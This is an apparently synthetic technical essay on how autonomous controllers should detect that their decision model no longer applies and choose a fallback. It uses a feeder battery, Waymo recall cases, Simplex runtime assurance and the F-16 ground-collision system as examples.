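# What an autonomous controller should fall back to when its decision model no longer applies

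## What a fallback target is and why a controller needs one

An autonomous controller reads measurements and issues commands to a physical system without a person approving each command. Control engineers call that system the plant, and it can be a power line, a car or a patient's blood glucose. To choose a command, the controller has to predict what each candidate would do, and it makes that prediction with its decision model. The model can be a set of equations that an engineer wrote down, a neural network fitted to past data, or a mixture. Every decision model works over a limited range of conditions, and the range over which somebody has shown it to work is its validity envelope.

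*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that every autonomous system will at some point meet conditions outside its validated envelope. It argues that engineers should design the fallback as an operating regime with its own rules, so that nobody has to improvise one when that happens. The trigger is the test whose result makes the controller leave normal operation. The fallback target is the state, configuration or person to which control then passes.

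### A battery on a feeder

A distribution feeder is a line that carries power from a substation to a district's customers, and its voltage has to stay within a band, often 5 percent either side of nominal. Suppose a utility installs a battery toward the far end of a feeder. The battery stores 2 megawatt-hours and charges or discharges at up to 0.5 megawatts, the same size as each of ten batteries in a simulated 20-kilovolt network in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (Zhang, 2026). Discharging raises the voltage nearby and charging lowers it. A neural network trained on two years of feeder data sets the battery's power every few minutes. The evenings in those data are much alike. Demand rises, voltage falls toward the far end of the line, and discharging the battery raises it again.

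One evening a crew is repairing a damaged span, and the utility feeds the line from its other end. The battery is now next to the source. Voltage at its terminals is just under the upper limit, while voltage for customers at the new far end is too low. No evening in the training data had this pattern. The neural network still produces a command, as it does for any input, and that command may well be full discharge, because low voltage on the line has always coincided with full discharge. Here, full discharge can push voltage for the nearby customers over the limit while doing little for the distant ones.

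Zhang lists less dramatic ways for a controller to end up in conditions its training didn't cover, including heatwave demand, irregular cloud shadow over solar panels, and ageing cables whose slow drift looks like noise. In such conditions a learned controller can produce "confident yet suboptimal or unsafe actions", but it can also work well. *Federated Physics-Grounded Reinforcement Learning for Distributed Stability Control in Smart Grids* (2026) describes a learned controller that stabilized a simulated grid after a fault excluded from its training. A model is therefore unproven in conditions missing from its training, but not necessarily wrong. Since an operator can't tell at the time whether the model is wrong, the designer has to plan for the case where it is.

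The battery could fall back in four ways.

The controller could take no action, meaning that it sends no new command. Depending on the inverter (the power electronics between the cells and the line), the output may then drop to zero or stay at the last value. If it stays at 0.5 megawatts, a full battery keeps discharging for four hours.

It could move to a minimal-risk state, a stable condition that the designers chose in advance to keep risk low. Here that might mean ramping down to zero power over several minutes and then opening the switch. The battery would then be at rest, but the feeder would lose support that its operators may have counted on. Stopping does more harm in some other systems. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is holding a person up.

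A handoff would transfer control to a person, most likely an operator in the utility's control room who sets the battery's power remotely. The operator may know about the repair crew, which the controller's inputs don't show. But the operator needs time to read and understand the alarm, and the battery has to do something in the meantime.

Finally, it could return to the last authorized state, which is the settings, limits and behavior most recently approved by someone with the authority to do so, together with the conditions the approval covers. For the battery, this would probably be a droop curve, a fixed rule that ties its power to the voltage at its terminals, plus limits on how far it may charge or drain. Tonight the terminal voltage is high, so the curve would have the battery absorb power, the reverse of the learned command. But if the engineer who approved the curve assumed the usual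 feed, the approval may be stale, meaning the configuration no longer suits the plant, its surroundings or its operators.

Falling back to a droop curve need not lose much performance. *Reinforcement Learning for Vehicle-to-Grid Voltage Regulation* (Wang, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) compared a learned controller of parked car batteries with a droop curve. The two performed comparably in normal conditions, and under heavy overload the learned controller came within 10 percent of the droop curve's voltage recovery. In *PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulation benchmark for learned grid controllers, a feeder stayed within its voltage band under ordinary conditions with either a droop rule or no control at all. With a narrower band, both broke the limits, but the droop rule did so by about a third less. Both studies were simulations, and neither tested a feeder that had been switched to supply from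 its other end.

### Why the failed model cannot choose the fallback

The controller can't rely on its usual method of scoring options and picking the best to choose among the four targets. Each score is a prediction by the decision model, and the model's predictions are no longer reliable in these conditions.

Choosing the target with the highest predicted score makes this worse. Suppose the four targets are equally good and the model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The chosen target will then look better than it is by about 1.03σ on average, because the expected maximum of four standard normal draws is about 1.03. Inside the envelope, σ is small and this overestimate hardly matters. Outside it, σ may exceed any real difference between the targets, and the ranking then mostly reflects the errors. Real errors are also likely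 to be biased, so a network trained on evenings when discharging helped will tend to overrate whichever target keeps the battery discharging.

A controller can sometimes use its model's uncertainty estimates to discount the scores. However, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of controllers that plan with learned models, collects cases in which those estimates were unreliable enough to hurt planning. It adds that good calibration on average does not show good calibration on the plans a planner selects, since the planner keeps selecting the most attractive predictions.

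That leaves two ways to choose. People can make the choice beforehand, or the choice can rest on something independent of the failed model.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) gives an example of a fallback chosen in advance, for data centers whose controller checks its actions against a digital twin, a running simulation of the facility. When the twin is unavailable, the controller may take only actions from a fixed list, none of which raises power draw, moves workloads or changes routing, and it defers all others. The engineers who wrote such a list also relied on some model of the facility, but they had time to debate and test it, which a controller in unfamiliar conditions does not.

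Zhang's design mostly takes the independent route. Several copies of a network estimate the future cost of the learned command, and when they disagree by more than a threshold, an optimizer that works from the equations of power flow chooses the command instead. At one threshold setting, the optimizer took over in 75.8 percent of held-out episodes and removed 94.0 percent of the excess constraint cost in the critical states. At a looser setting, it took over in 61.5 percent and removed 88.0 percent. The fallback therefore worked well in simulation, but it replaced the learned controller in most episodes. The trigger also still depends on learned networks, and the optimizer has a model of its own, so it will repeat tonight's mistake if its map of the network shows the old feed.

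Independence therefore depends on what the two sides share. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, requires that a checker have valid constraints, enough time, and failure modes sufficiently independent of the policy it checks. It also cites work in which supply-voltage problems caused bit errors, a risk that otherwise isolated components can share. Shared power also matters for the backup controller, the simpler controller that takes the plant to the fallback target and keeps it there. If the battery's backup controller draws its power from the same feeder, it is most likely to fail on the nights when it is needed. Dai and colleagues similarly doubt that one AI model can safeguard another, because they expect both to have learned from the same data and to have the same blind spots.

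Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when a safety argument can ignore the learned controller. A gate computes a set of permitted actions without relying on the controller's current proposal. If the proposal is in the set, the plant executes it; if not, a separately certified fallback takes over. Let $\bar\alpha_t$ bound the chance that the set at step $t$ contains any action that would break the safety requirement or make the fallback unreachable, and let $\eta$ bound the chance that the fallback's design-time certificate fails. The probability of a violation over the whole run is at most $\sum_t \bar\alpha_t + \eta$. This bound holds whatever generates the proposals, as long as they can reach the actuator only through the gate.

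The guarantee fails if the gate tests proposals one at a time and the controller may retry, as when a failed controller proposes one fallback after another until something passes. If each bad proposal has an independent 5 percent chance of being admitted, the chance that at least one gets through is 40 percent for ten proposals and 92 percent for fifty. The theorem also takes the certificate as given, but someone has to produce it at design time, and that takes most of the labor.

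The best argument against choosing a fallback in advance is that a robot can plan one when it needs it, as Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) showed in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*. Their system starts from written descriptions of refuges, such as "empty flat roofs" for a drone. During normal flight, a vision-language model marks matching places in the camera image and stores their coordinates, and another model lists hazards to avoid. When a separate monitor raises an alarm, a conventional planner finds a path to a stored refuge around anything that resembles a listed hazard. The system improved safety and planning success in simulation and on a real drone, but the vision-language model sometimes marked spots near people or cars. Balanced accuracy at recognizing hazards in data from a walking robot ranged from 0.66 to 0.90, depending on the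 text-embedding model.

So a fallback need not be fixed in every detail. But the drone's kinds of refuge were listed before takeoff, and its planner relied on equations of motion that a burning roof does not change. For the battery, the equivalent is how voltage responds to power, which the repair crew changed.

### A broken part, an unfamiliar condition, an ordinary mistake

People often speak of the controller "failing" in all three of these situations, and the right fallback differs among them.

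A voltage sensor that sticks at its afternoon reading is a component fault. In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) define a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause an element to fail, following ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. On the evening of the rerouted feed, every part works, but the operating condition lies outside the validity envelope. *Towards Safe World Models* classes this as a coverage failure if the training data never included that condition.

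The model can also be wrong on a hot evening of a kind that appears hundreds of times in the data. Perhaps the network's internal summary of the feeder omits the substation transformer's setting, so the summary is the same for two states that need opposite commands. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) defines the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is right, $\{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $\Omega$ gives the correct answer. Scope can differ from training range in both directions. The controller coped with the excluded grid fault, which was outside the training range, but fails on the hot evening, which is inside it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes the same problem in aviation, where an image can look valid and yield a confident number even though the internal features that normally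 support that number are missing.

ISO standards make a similar distinction. According to *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026), ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but are still inadequate.

For the battery, this distinction determines which fallback targets are suitable. A droop curve depends on the measured terminal voltage, so a stuck sensor makes it unreliable too, and zero power or a human operator is the better choice. With the rerouted feed, the sensor still works and a droop curve is at least plausible. On the hot evening, every condition of the approval holds and nothing looks unfamiliar, so the fallback may never start, which is a detection problem.

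The usual safety vocabulary comes from the world of faults. In the definitions of Stolte and colleagues:

- A fail-safe system stops providing its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps risk acceptable.
- A system in degraded operation (they write "fail-degraded") keeps providing its function at acceptable risk, with less than normal performance.
- A fail-operational system keeps providing its function at acceptable risk with at least normal performance.

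*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) still uses this taxonomy, though usage varies. Shinde and colleagues count pulling over onto the shoulder as degraded operation, whereas Stolte and colleagues discuss it under fail-safe. Each label holds only for a stated combination of faults, and the scheme assumes that the specification was adequate. A second computer running a copy of the battery's network makes the system fail-operational against the loss of the first computer, but it doesn't help with the rerouted feed because both copies issue the same command.

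### Reloading settings does not restore the plant

When a controller returns to the last approved configuration, the inverter can reload its droop curve in moments, but restoring the battery's charge can take hours. If the battery was at 80 percent when the engineer signed the approval and is at 20 percent now, recharging it to 80 percent takes at least 2.4 hours at full power, and the energy has to come from the same troubled feeder.

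Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, make the distinction for software agents, which are programs built on language models that act through tools. An agent can always roll back its internal record, but only some of its effects on the world. They sort actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those with an exact inverse, those that allow only compensation (such as a correction sent after a mistaken email), and those that allow neither reversal nor compensation. The battery has examples of each. Reading a meter changes nothing, and a change to a setting can be reversed exactly. Discharged energy can be replaced by recharging, with losses and at the current price. Overvoltage that burns out an appliance does permanent damage.

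Even in software, reverting a change takes preparation. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls for a tested rollback procedure that covers tool versions, memory formats and routing as well as the old configuration. It also calls for designers to identify irreversible side effects before they enable a change.

With physical plants, engineers who speak of "recovery" usually mean movement forward. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (2024) defines it as bringing the plant from its present state to one that meets a stated condition, such as grid voltages within a safe range. Sridhar, Ivanov and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Checkpointing and Recovery of Hierarchical Cyber-Physical Systems*, do save checkpoints of a physical system, but what they recover is an estimate of where the system is now. When a sensor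 goes bad, their method takes the last trusted estimate and replays the commands $u$ issued since, one step at a time, until it reaches the present. In the simplest, linear case each step turns the estimate $\hat{x}_j$ into the next one by

$$\hat{x}_{j+1} = A\,\hat{x}_j + B\,u_j,$$

where $A$ describes how the system evolves by itself and $B$ how it responds to commands. That suits a stuck sensor on an otherwise familiar plant. On the rerouted feeder, $A$ and $B$ describe the old arrangement, so the replay would depend on a model that no longer applies.

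A reloaded configuration is therefore applied to the plant in its present condition, which the people who approved it may not have considered. So a last authorized state has to include the conditions under which it was approved. If an engineer approved a droop curve for a battery between 20 and 90 percent charged, that approval doesn't cover a battery at 8 percent, but the curve will still load.

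## Recognizing that the decision model no longer applies

A battery charge of 8 percent is easy to detect because the controller measures the charge and can compare it with the approved range. The rerouted feeder is harder to detect because nothing at the battery measures which end of the line is live. The controller has to infer the change from other readings, or the control room has to report it.

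### What a trigger can test

The simplest triggers check only the inputs. A timer catches readings that stop arriving; automated insulin pumps, for example, run one when glucose readings stop. A timer misses a stuck voltage sensor, which can keep sending an old value with a fresh timestamp, so the controller also has to check that the value still varies. A range check rejects values that the plant could hardly produce, such as a line voltage of zero while the inverter is delivering power. All of these checks pass on the evening of the rerouted feed, because every reading is correct.

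A test of the validity envelope compares present conditions with those under which the model was shown to work, and it has to check combinations of conditions. The feeder's records may well contain high terminal voltage at four in the morning and heavy demand at seven in the evening. High voltage and heavy demand would then each pass separately, even though the records never contain them together. The controller also needs outside information to detect some conditions. A status signal from the feeder's switches, for example, would reveal the new supply arrangement immediately.

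The controller can also predict the terminal voltage at the next check and subtract that prediction from the measured value. If this prediction error grows and stays large, the model is wrong about something, but the controller can't tell what from the error alone. To test more directly for a changed plant, it can estimate how far the voltage moves per kilowatt, which is part of what $B$ describes in the linear model above. A battery near the source moves the voltage less than one at the far end, so a small deliberate change in power might expose the rerouting. However, this probe is itself a command issued in unknown conditions, and ordinary noise may hide its effect.

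Finally, the controller can compare its command with the battery's measured output. If it commands 0.1 megawatts and the meter still shows 0.5, the inverter or the wiring to it is at fault. On the rerouted feed, the output matches the command and only the voltage responds unexpectedly.

The trigger's finding also limits where control can go next, because a target is unusable if it depends on the thing that has failed. For the battery, the options are roughly these:

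| Finding | No action | Minimal-risk state | Handoff | Last authorized state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage reading missing or old | Briefly | Yes, if shutdown needs no voltage reading | Yes, if the operator has another reading | Not a droop curve; perhaps a fixed power setting |
| Voltage reading outside its possible range | Briefly | Yes, if shutdown needs no voltage reading | Yes, if the operator has another reading | Not a droop curve; perhaps a fixed power setting |
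| Link to the control room lost | Briefly | Yes | On site only | Yes, from a copy stored at the battery |
| Conditions outside the envelope | Zero output, perhaps; holding the last value is risky | Yes, if its own envelope is wider | Yes | Only if the approval covers them |
| Prediction error growing | Zero output, perhaps; holding the last value is risky | Yes, if it works without the model | Yes, with little diagnosis to offer | Yes, if it works without the model |
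| Plant changed | Zero output, perhaps; holding the last value is risky | Only if stopping is safe in the new arrangement | Yes | Only if the approval covers the new arrangement |
| Commands without their expected effect on output | No, the output is already out of control | Only through a separate device, such as the switch | Only through a separate device or a crew on site | No, it acts through the same inverter |

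Several rows can apply at once, leaving only the fallback targets that none of them rules out. For example, a storm that damages the line and cuts the link rules out remote handoff and probably the droop curve.

### Thresholds, timers and false alarms

A controller that checks every five minutes makes 288 checks a day. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent per check, it leaves normal operation needlessly about twice a week, or 105 times a year. If crews reroute the feeder twice a year and the trigger catches both occasions, 98 percent of its alarms are still false, and operators will probably learn to dismiss them. Six separate triggers with the same rate would produce about twelve needless reversions a week if they rarely fired together.

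A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection. A persistence timer, which makes the controller wait until the condition has lasted for several checks, has the same two effects. How much delay each adds depends on how they are combined. Suppose the prediction errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the rerouting shifts their mean upward by 2σ. The following rules then perform very differently:

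| Rule for leaving normal operation | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting the rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| One error above 3.09σ | 3.5 days | 36 minutes |
| One error above 4σ | 110 days | 3.7 hours |
| Three in a row above 3.09σ | 9,500 years | 37 hours |
| Three in a row above 1.28σ | 3.9 days | 26 minutes |
| Running sum | about 3.7 days | about 17 minutes |

The running sum starts at zero and follows $S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + e_t/\sigma - 1)$, where $e_t$ is the prediction error. The trigger fires when $S_t$ passes 2.7. The running sum does best here because it adds up moderate errors that a single-check threshold would discard. Adding a timer to an already strict threshold does worst, since the battery could run on the wrong model for a day and a half.

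The 9,500-year figure also holds only if false alarms are independent, but a passing cloud or a noisy sensor tends to spoil several consecutive checks. If each false alarm has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another at the next check, and the overall rate stays at 0.1 percent, three in a row occur about once every four weeks.

The right balance depends on how much harm a needless reversion does. For the battery it may do little, since a droop curve performed about as well as the learned controller in Wang and colleagues' vehicle-to-grid simulations. For a car, a false alarm is itself a hazard if it makes the car stop in a freeway lane.

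Hysteresis means using a stricter condition for returning to normal operation than for leaving it. The controller might switch to the fallback when the error passes 3σ and return only after the error has stayed below 1σ for half an hour. Without that gap, a signal hovering near the threshold switches the controller back and forth. On the feeder, the fallback itself can cause the switching. The droop curve absorbs power, the terminal voltage falls, the trigger clears, and the learned controller resumes discharging and pushes the voltage up again. A wider gap only slows this cycle. To end it, the controller must wait for evidence that the original cause is gone, such as confirmation from the control room that the usual feed is back.

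### Why the model's own confidence is weak evidence

It is tempting to use the learned model's confidence as the trigger, since the model already computes it. Take a very simple model whose output is the probability that discharging is right,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $z$ is the number of percentage points by which the voltage lies below nominal. At 2 points below, $p$ is 0.88, and at 4 points it is 0.98. At 10 points, further than anything in the records, it is 0.99995. The model is most confident where it has no data, because $p$ reflects distance from the boundary between discharging and not discharging, and nothing in the formula reflects distance from the training data. A large network draws a more complicated curve, but its training still constrains that curve only where there are examples.

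Comparing several separately trained copies is better, since they can disagree on inputs unlike their training data, but they won't always do so. Copies that all learned to discharge at low voltage from the same two years of evening data may well agree on the rerouted feed.

Zhang's disagreement test is one such runtime monitor, a program that watches the controller in operation. In simulation, tightening its threshold halved the remaining excess constraint cost in critical states, but the backup optimizer then took over in about three out of four episodes. Some of those takeovers were surely needed, so that share isn't a false-alarm rate. Still, a fallback that runs this often is effectively a second main controller, and its designers should test it as one.

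The hazard recognizer of Ganai and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hazards caught and the share of harmless cases passed) of 0.90 at best. If its two error rates were equal, a battery monitor with the same accuracy would raise about 29 false alarms over 288 checks a day. The comparison is loose because the tasks differ, but it suggests how far a raw monitor can be from a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, and why designers add timers or running sums.

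### From signal to authority

Dai and colleagues connect detection to response in what they call a "signal-trigger-action authority loop". They suggest signals such as the margin left before a safety limit, change-detection statistics, counts of how often a constraint binds, signs of instability in a queue, and the rate of events that tend to precede near misses. When another program has to repair a learned plan before it can run, they log the repair and treat repeated repairs as a warning. For the battery, the equivalent warning would be a limiter that keeps clipping the network's commands.

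The response then escalates. A breach of a hard threshold shrinks the set of actions the controller may take. If breaches persist, the controller reverts to a conservative policy. If the high-risk state continues, a person must authorize each action. Designers assign an owner to each escalation in advance, and the system logs the state, trigger, action and rationale for each one. Dai and colleagues would calibrate the thresholds against missed detections, false alarms, delay and the workload of the people who review the alarms. The calculation above did not include that workload.

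The proposal is conceptual and includes no measurements. Its graded start makes sense for the battery: capping discharge at 0.1 megawatts on the first alarm does little harm if the alarm is false, and it limits a wrong command to roughly a fifth of its effect on voltage. The suspect model still controls the battery within the cap, however, so the cap allows more time to respond but doesn't replace the reversion. Faster systems have less time. A car at 65 miles per hour covers about 290 meters in ten seconds, so it may have to skip the middle steps.

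### Waymo's recalls in 2026

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed several recalls in 2026 with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The filings often indicate whether the car failed to recognize a condition or recognized it and responded badly. This distinction matters because better detection fixes only the first kind of failure.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted for 3,871 vehicles, describes how six cars in Phoenix "did not recognize" ramp-closure signs on April 11 and 19 and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Road authorities had planned these closures, so the information existed outside the cars, much as the control room knew about the repair crew on the feeder.

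On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. Waymo says in the same filing that the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the zone. Waymo addressed both possible causes by improving recognition, raising the priority of construction zones, and making the car slow down when it detects that it *may* be in one. This last change triggers a mild action at a low threshold, as in the first step of the loop that Dai and colleagues propose.

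Flooding shows more clearly how a car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes an unoccupied Waymo car on a 40-mile-per-hour road that detected potentially untraversable water on April 20, slowed down, and drove on into the flooded section. As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the approved scope of operation, using weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. These restrictions depend on conditions Waymo can check before a car reaches the water, rather than on the car detecting it.

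At manually directed intersections, the failure seems to have come after the car recognized that an officer was directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If so, the car recognized manual control but resumed normal driving too early, since losing sight of an officer is not evidence that the officer has left. The school-bus defect in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) is similar, because cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off again before it had switched off its lights or retracted its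 stop arm. Both look like faults in the condition for returning to normal driving.

Waymo completed the update for manual traffic control on November 6, before it filed that recall. Such a fix needs checking in service, as the school-bus update shows. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA is investigating whether the school-bus update failed, and most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy.

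Waymo's problem with closed freeway lanes also recurred after a software fix. All its driverless cars had the construction-zone software by June 29, yet a new recall covering 4,488 vehicles lists eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6. Waymo updated the software again on November 6, but three cars entered coned-off lanes on November 9. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the defect as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which again includes both recognition and response. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events, and Rivers notes that the remedy for now is to keep the cars off freeways.

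A day after the November 9 incursion, another Waymo tried to pass police who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions* that a patrol car with its lights on weaves across all lanes to hold traffic back. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked it. Footage can't show whether the car recognized the traffic break, because it would have behaved the same way whether it mistook the patrol cars for slow traffic or identified a police maneuver but gave it too low a priority.

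The incursions came in clusters, with five cars on April 19, seven on May 18 and three on November 9. Every car runs much the same software, so if one mishandles a closure, the next is likely to do the same. An incident rate averaged over the fleet hides this clustering, but a trigger based on several cars having trouble at one place would detect it and could warn the cars behind.

Waymo does have a slower loop of this kind, run by people. Its Field Safety Committee met the day after the April 19 events and again the day after the May 18 events, and restricted freeway driving both times. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, rather than Waymo, then barred the cars from California freeways from November 11, citing incursions that kept recurring despite corrective actions.

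## Checking that a fallback target can be reached and is safe to stay in

When the trigger fires, the controller has to get the plant from wherever it is to the fallback target, and the plant then has to stay there. Designers can check four conditions in advance, and the battery can fail any of them:

- The target has to be reachable from the present state. If it requires a half-full battery, a battery at 8 percent needs at least 1.7 hours of charging to get there.
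- The way there has to be safe. If the battery takes several minutes to ramp down from full discharge, voltage for nearby customers may stay over the limit for part of that time.
- The plant has to be safe at the target for as long as help may take. Suppose the battery must supply 0.2 megawatts while a crew works for two hours. That takes 0.4 megawatt-hours, and a battery at 8 percent runs flat after 48 minutes.
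- The sensors, actuators and power that still work have to be enough. A switch with a dead motor won't open, however sensible it would be to open it.

### States that still leave a way out

Runtime assurance means monitoring a controller while it runs and overriding it when safety requires. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, set out the mathematics, starting with the constraint set $\mathcal{C}_A$, which contains every state that breaks no limit at this moment. Being in that set isn't enough. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can save it. They therefore define a safe set $\mathcal{C}_S$ as a part of the constraint set that the plant never leaves once it is inside:

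$$x(t_0)\in\mathcal{C}_S \implies x(t)\in\mathcal{C}_S \quad \text{for all } t\ge t_0.$$

A set is safe only under a particular controller, because the controller determines whether the plant stays inside it. A set is control-invariant if at least one controller can keep the plant inside it within the actuators' limits. The largest control-invariant set contains every state from which some controller can recover the plant. A given backup controller can usually recover it from only some of these states, which form that controller's recoverable region, $\mathcal{R}$. A backup that can only brake has a smaller recoverable region than one that can also steer.

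For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the region is easy to calculate. If the backup brakes at $a$ and the car travels at speed $v$, it needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop. At 20 meters per second (about 45 miles per hour) and 4 m/s² of braking, that is 50 meters. But the car keeps moving while the trigger detects the problem and the backup takes over. If those delays add up to $\tau$ and the speed stays constant meanwhile, the car needs

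$$d \ge v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car that travels at 20 meters per second and brakes at 4 meters per second squared needs 60 meters to stop if it takes 0.5 seconds to react, and 80 meters if it takes 1.5 seconds. If it has only 60 meters and takes 1.5 seconds to react, it starts braking 30 meters from the obstacle and hits it at 12.6 meters per second. To stop in time with that delay, it would have to drive at no more than 16.7 meters per second.

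Constant speed is also a generous assumption, since the controller in charge during the delay is the one that has just failed. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² for those 1.5 seconds, the car needs 98 meters. The general rule therefore has to allow for any command that the main controller might issue:

$$\mathrm{Reach}(x,\tau)\subseteq\mathcal{R},$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}(x,\tau)$ contains every state the plant could get to from $x$ within the delay. As soon as some of those states lie outside the recoverable region, the backup has to take over.

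*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, uses a similar test. A decision module runs every $\Delta$ seconds and switches to the safe controller if any possible controller could take the robot out of its safe set within $2\Delta$. The doubled interval means that if the module doesn't switch, the robot will stay in its safe set for at least $\Delta$ after the next check.

On the battery, this rule works well for charge but badly for voltage. With a check every five minutes, the rule has to cover the next ten minutes. Ten minutes at full power changes the charge by about 4 percentage points, so if an engineer approved a configuration for charge down to 20 percent, the system should switch at about 24 percent. But voltage follows power within seconds. On the rerouted feeder, one command for full discharge can push voltage past its limit long before the next check, so the rule would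 never let the learned controller run. The running-sum trigger, with its average delay of 17 minutes, is also too slow to protect voltage. The inverter needs its own fast voltage limit, and the slower trigger can then be used to determine whether the learned controller should keep running.

### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a way to enforce such a rule in a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, a dissertation written under Sha, describes this Simplex architecture as a technique for combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. In each control cycle:

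1. The main controller, which may be a neural network that nobody has verified, proposes a command.
2. The backup controller, which is simple enough to verify, computes a command of its own.
3. The decision logic predicts the state that the main controller's command would produce by the next cycle.
4. If that state is in the backup's recoverable region, with some margin, the main controller's command goes to the plant. If not, the backup's command does.

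A plant that starts in the recoverable region is still in it after either outcome, so the same argument applies to every later cycle. Like the bound by Wan and colleagues, the argument holds whatever the main controller proposes, so engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains why the logic tests the resulting state instead of the command. If an unverified program sorts a list, a simple checker can confirm that the result is in order. There is often no such way to check whether a control command is right, but it is safe to execute as long as the backup could recover from the resulting state. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example already in service. Its sophisticated main flight controller should stay within the stability envelope of a second controller based on the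 older 747's control laws. The unverified component can also be a person, such as a patient who presses a button for more painkiller from an infusion pump.

Several methods exist for setting the margin in the fourth step. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common one, which shrinks the recoverable region according to how far the state can move in one time step at its fastest rate of change. Damare, Roy and Smolka (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, use a barrier certificate, a function whose sign separates safe from unsafe states and which proves that the backup never crosses the boundary. They derive the switching condition from a Taylor expansion of that function, so the condition takes little computation to evaluate. They tested the method on a microgrid, a small local power network,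 with a neural controller trained by reinforcement learning. The method kept the microgrid safe even under adversarial attacks on the neural controller, and the switching conditions weren't overly conservative. This test resembles the battery's situation, except that the repair crew changes the equations of the grid and an attack on the controller doesn't.

Hobbs and colleagues also describe a system of this kind that has saved a life, the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. The main controller is the pilot. The system keeps predicting the path its single recovery maneuver would take, and starts the maneuver when that path would come within a buffer distance of the terrain. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn, and the jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft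 less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers wanted it to act late. After measuring when pilots would pull up, they counted a recovery as nuisance-free only if it started with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. They also ranked doing no harm above preventing collisions. The system doesn't start a recovery if a subsystem it relies on has failed, because a bad navigation reading could make it roll upside down and pull into the ground. This check enforces the fourth condition from the start of this section during flight.

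Simplex was originally meant to protect only against faults in the main controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that if the main controller, the backup and the decision logic all run on one operating system, a fault in that system can crash the backup or the decision logic and leave the plant unprotected. Sha asks engineers to verify that the complex software can't corrupt the simple part, that the simple part always runs on time, and that it works under every fault they have assumed. One of his proposals is to put the simple part on a separate programmable chip, where operating-system faults can't reach it.

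### Planners that keep an exit ready

In traffic, engineers can't map the recoverable region beforehand, because it depends on where everybody else is. They can, however, check one escape at a time. Hobbs and colleagues start with a small backup set $\mathcal{C}_b$ that is easy to show safe, such as a vehicle at rest in a safe location. Let $\phi(t;x)$ be the state after $t$ seconds of the backup maneuver from state $x$. Then $x$ is recoverable if

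$$\phi(t;x)\in\mathcal{C}_A \ \text{ for } 0\le t\le T \quad\text{and}\quad \phi(T;x)\in\mathcal{C}_b.$$

A simulation of a few seconds can show that a car will stay safe indefinitely, if the simulation is accurate and the car ends up somewhere it can safely stay. A car stopped in a lane with moving traffic, for example, is safe only if the traffic behind it stops too.

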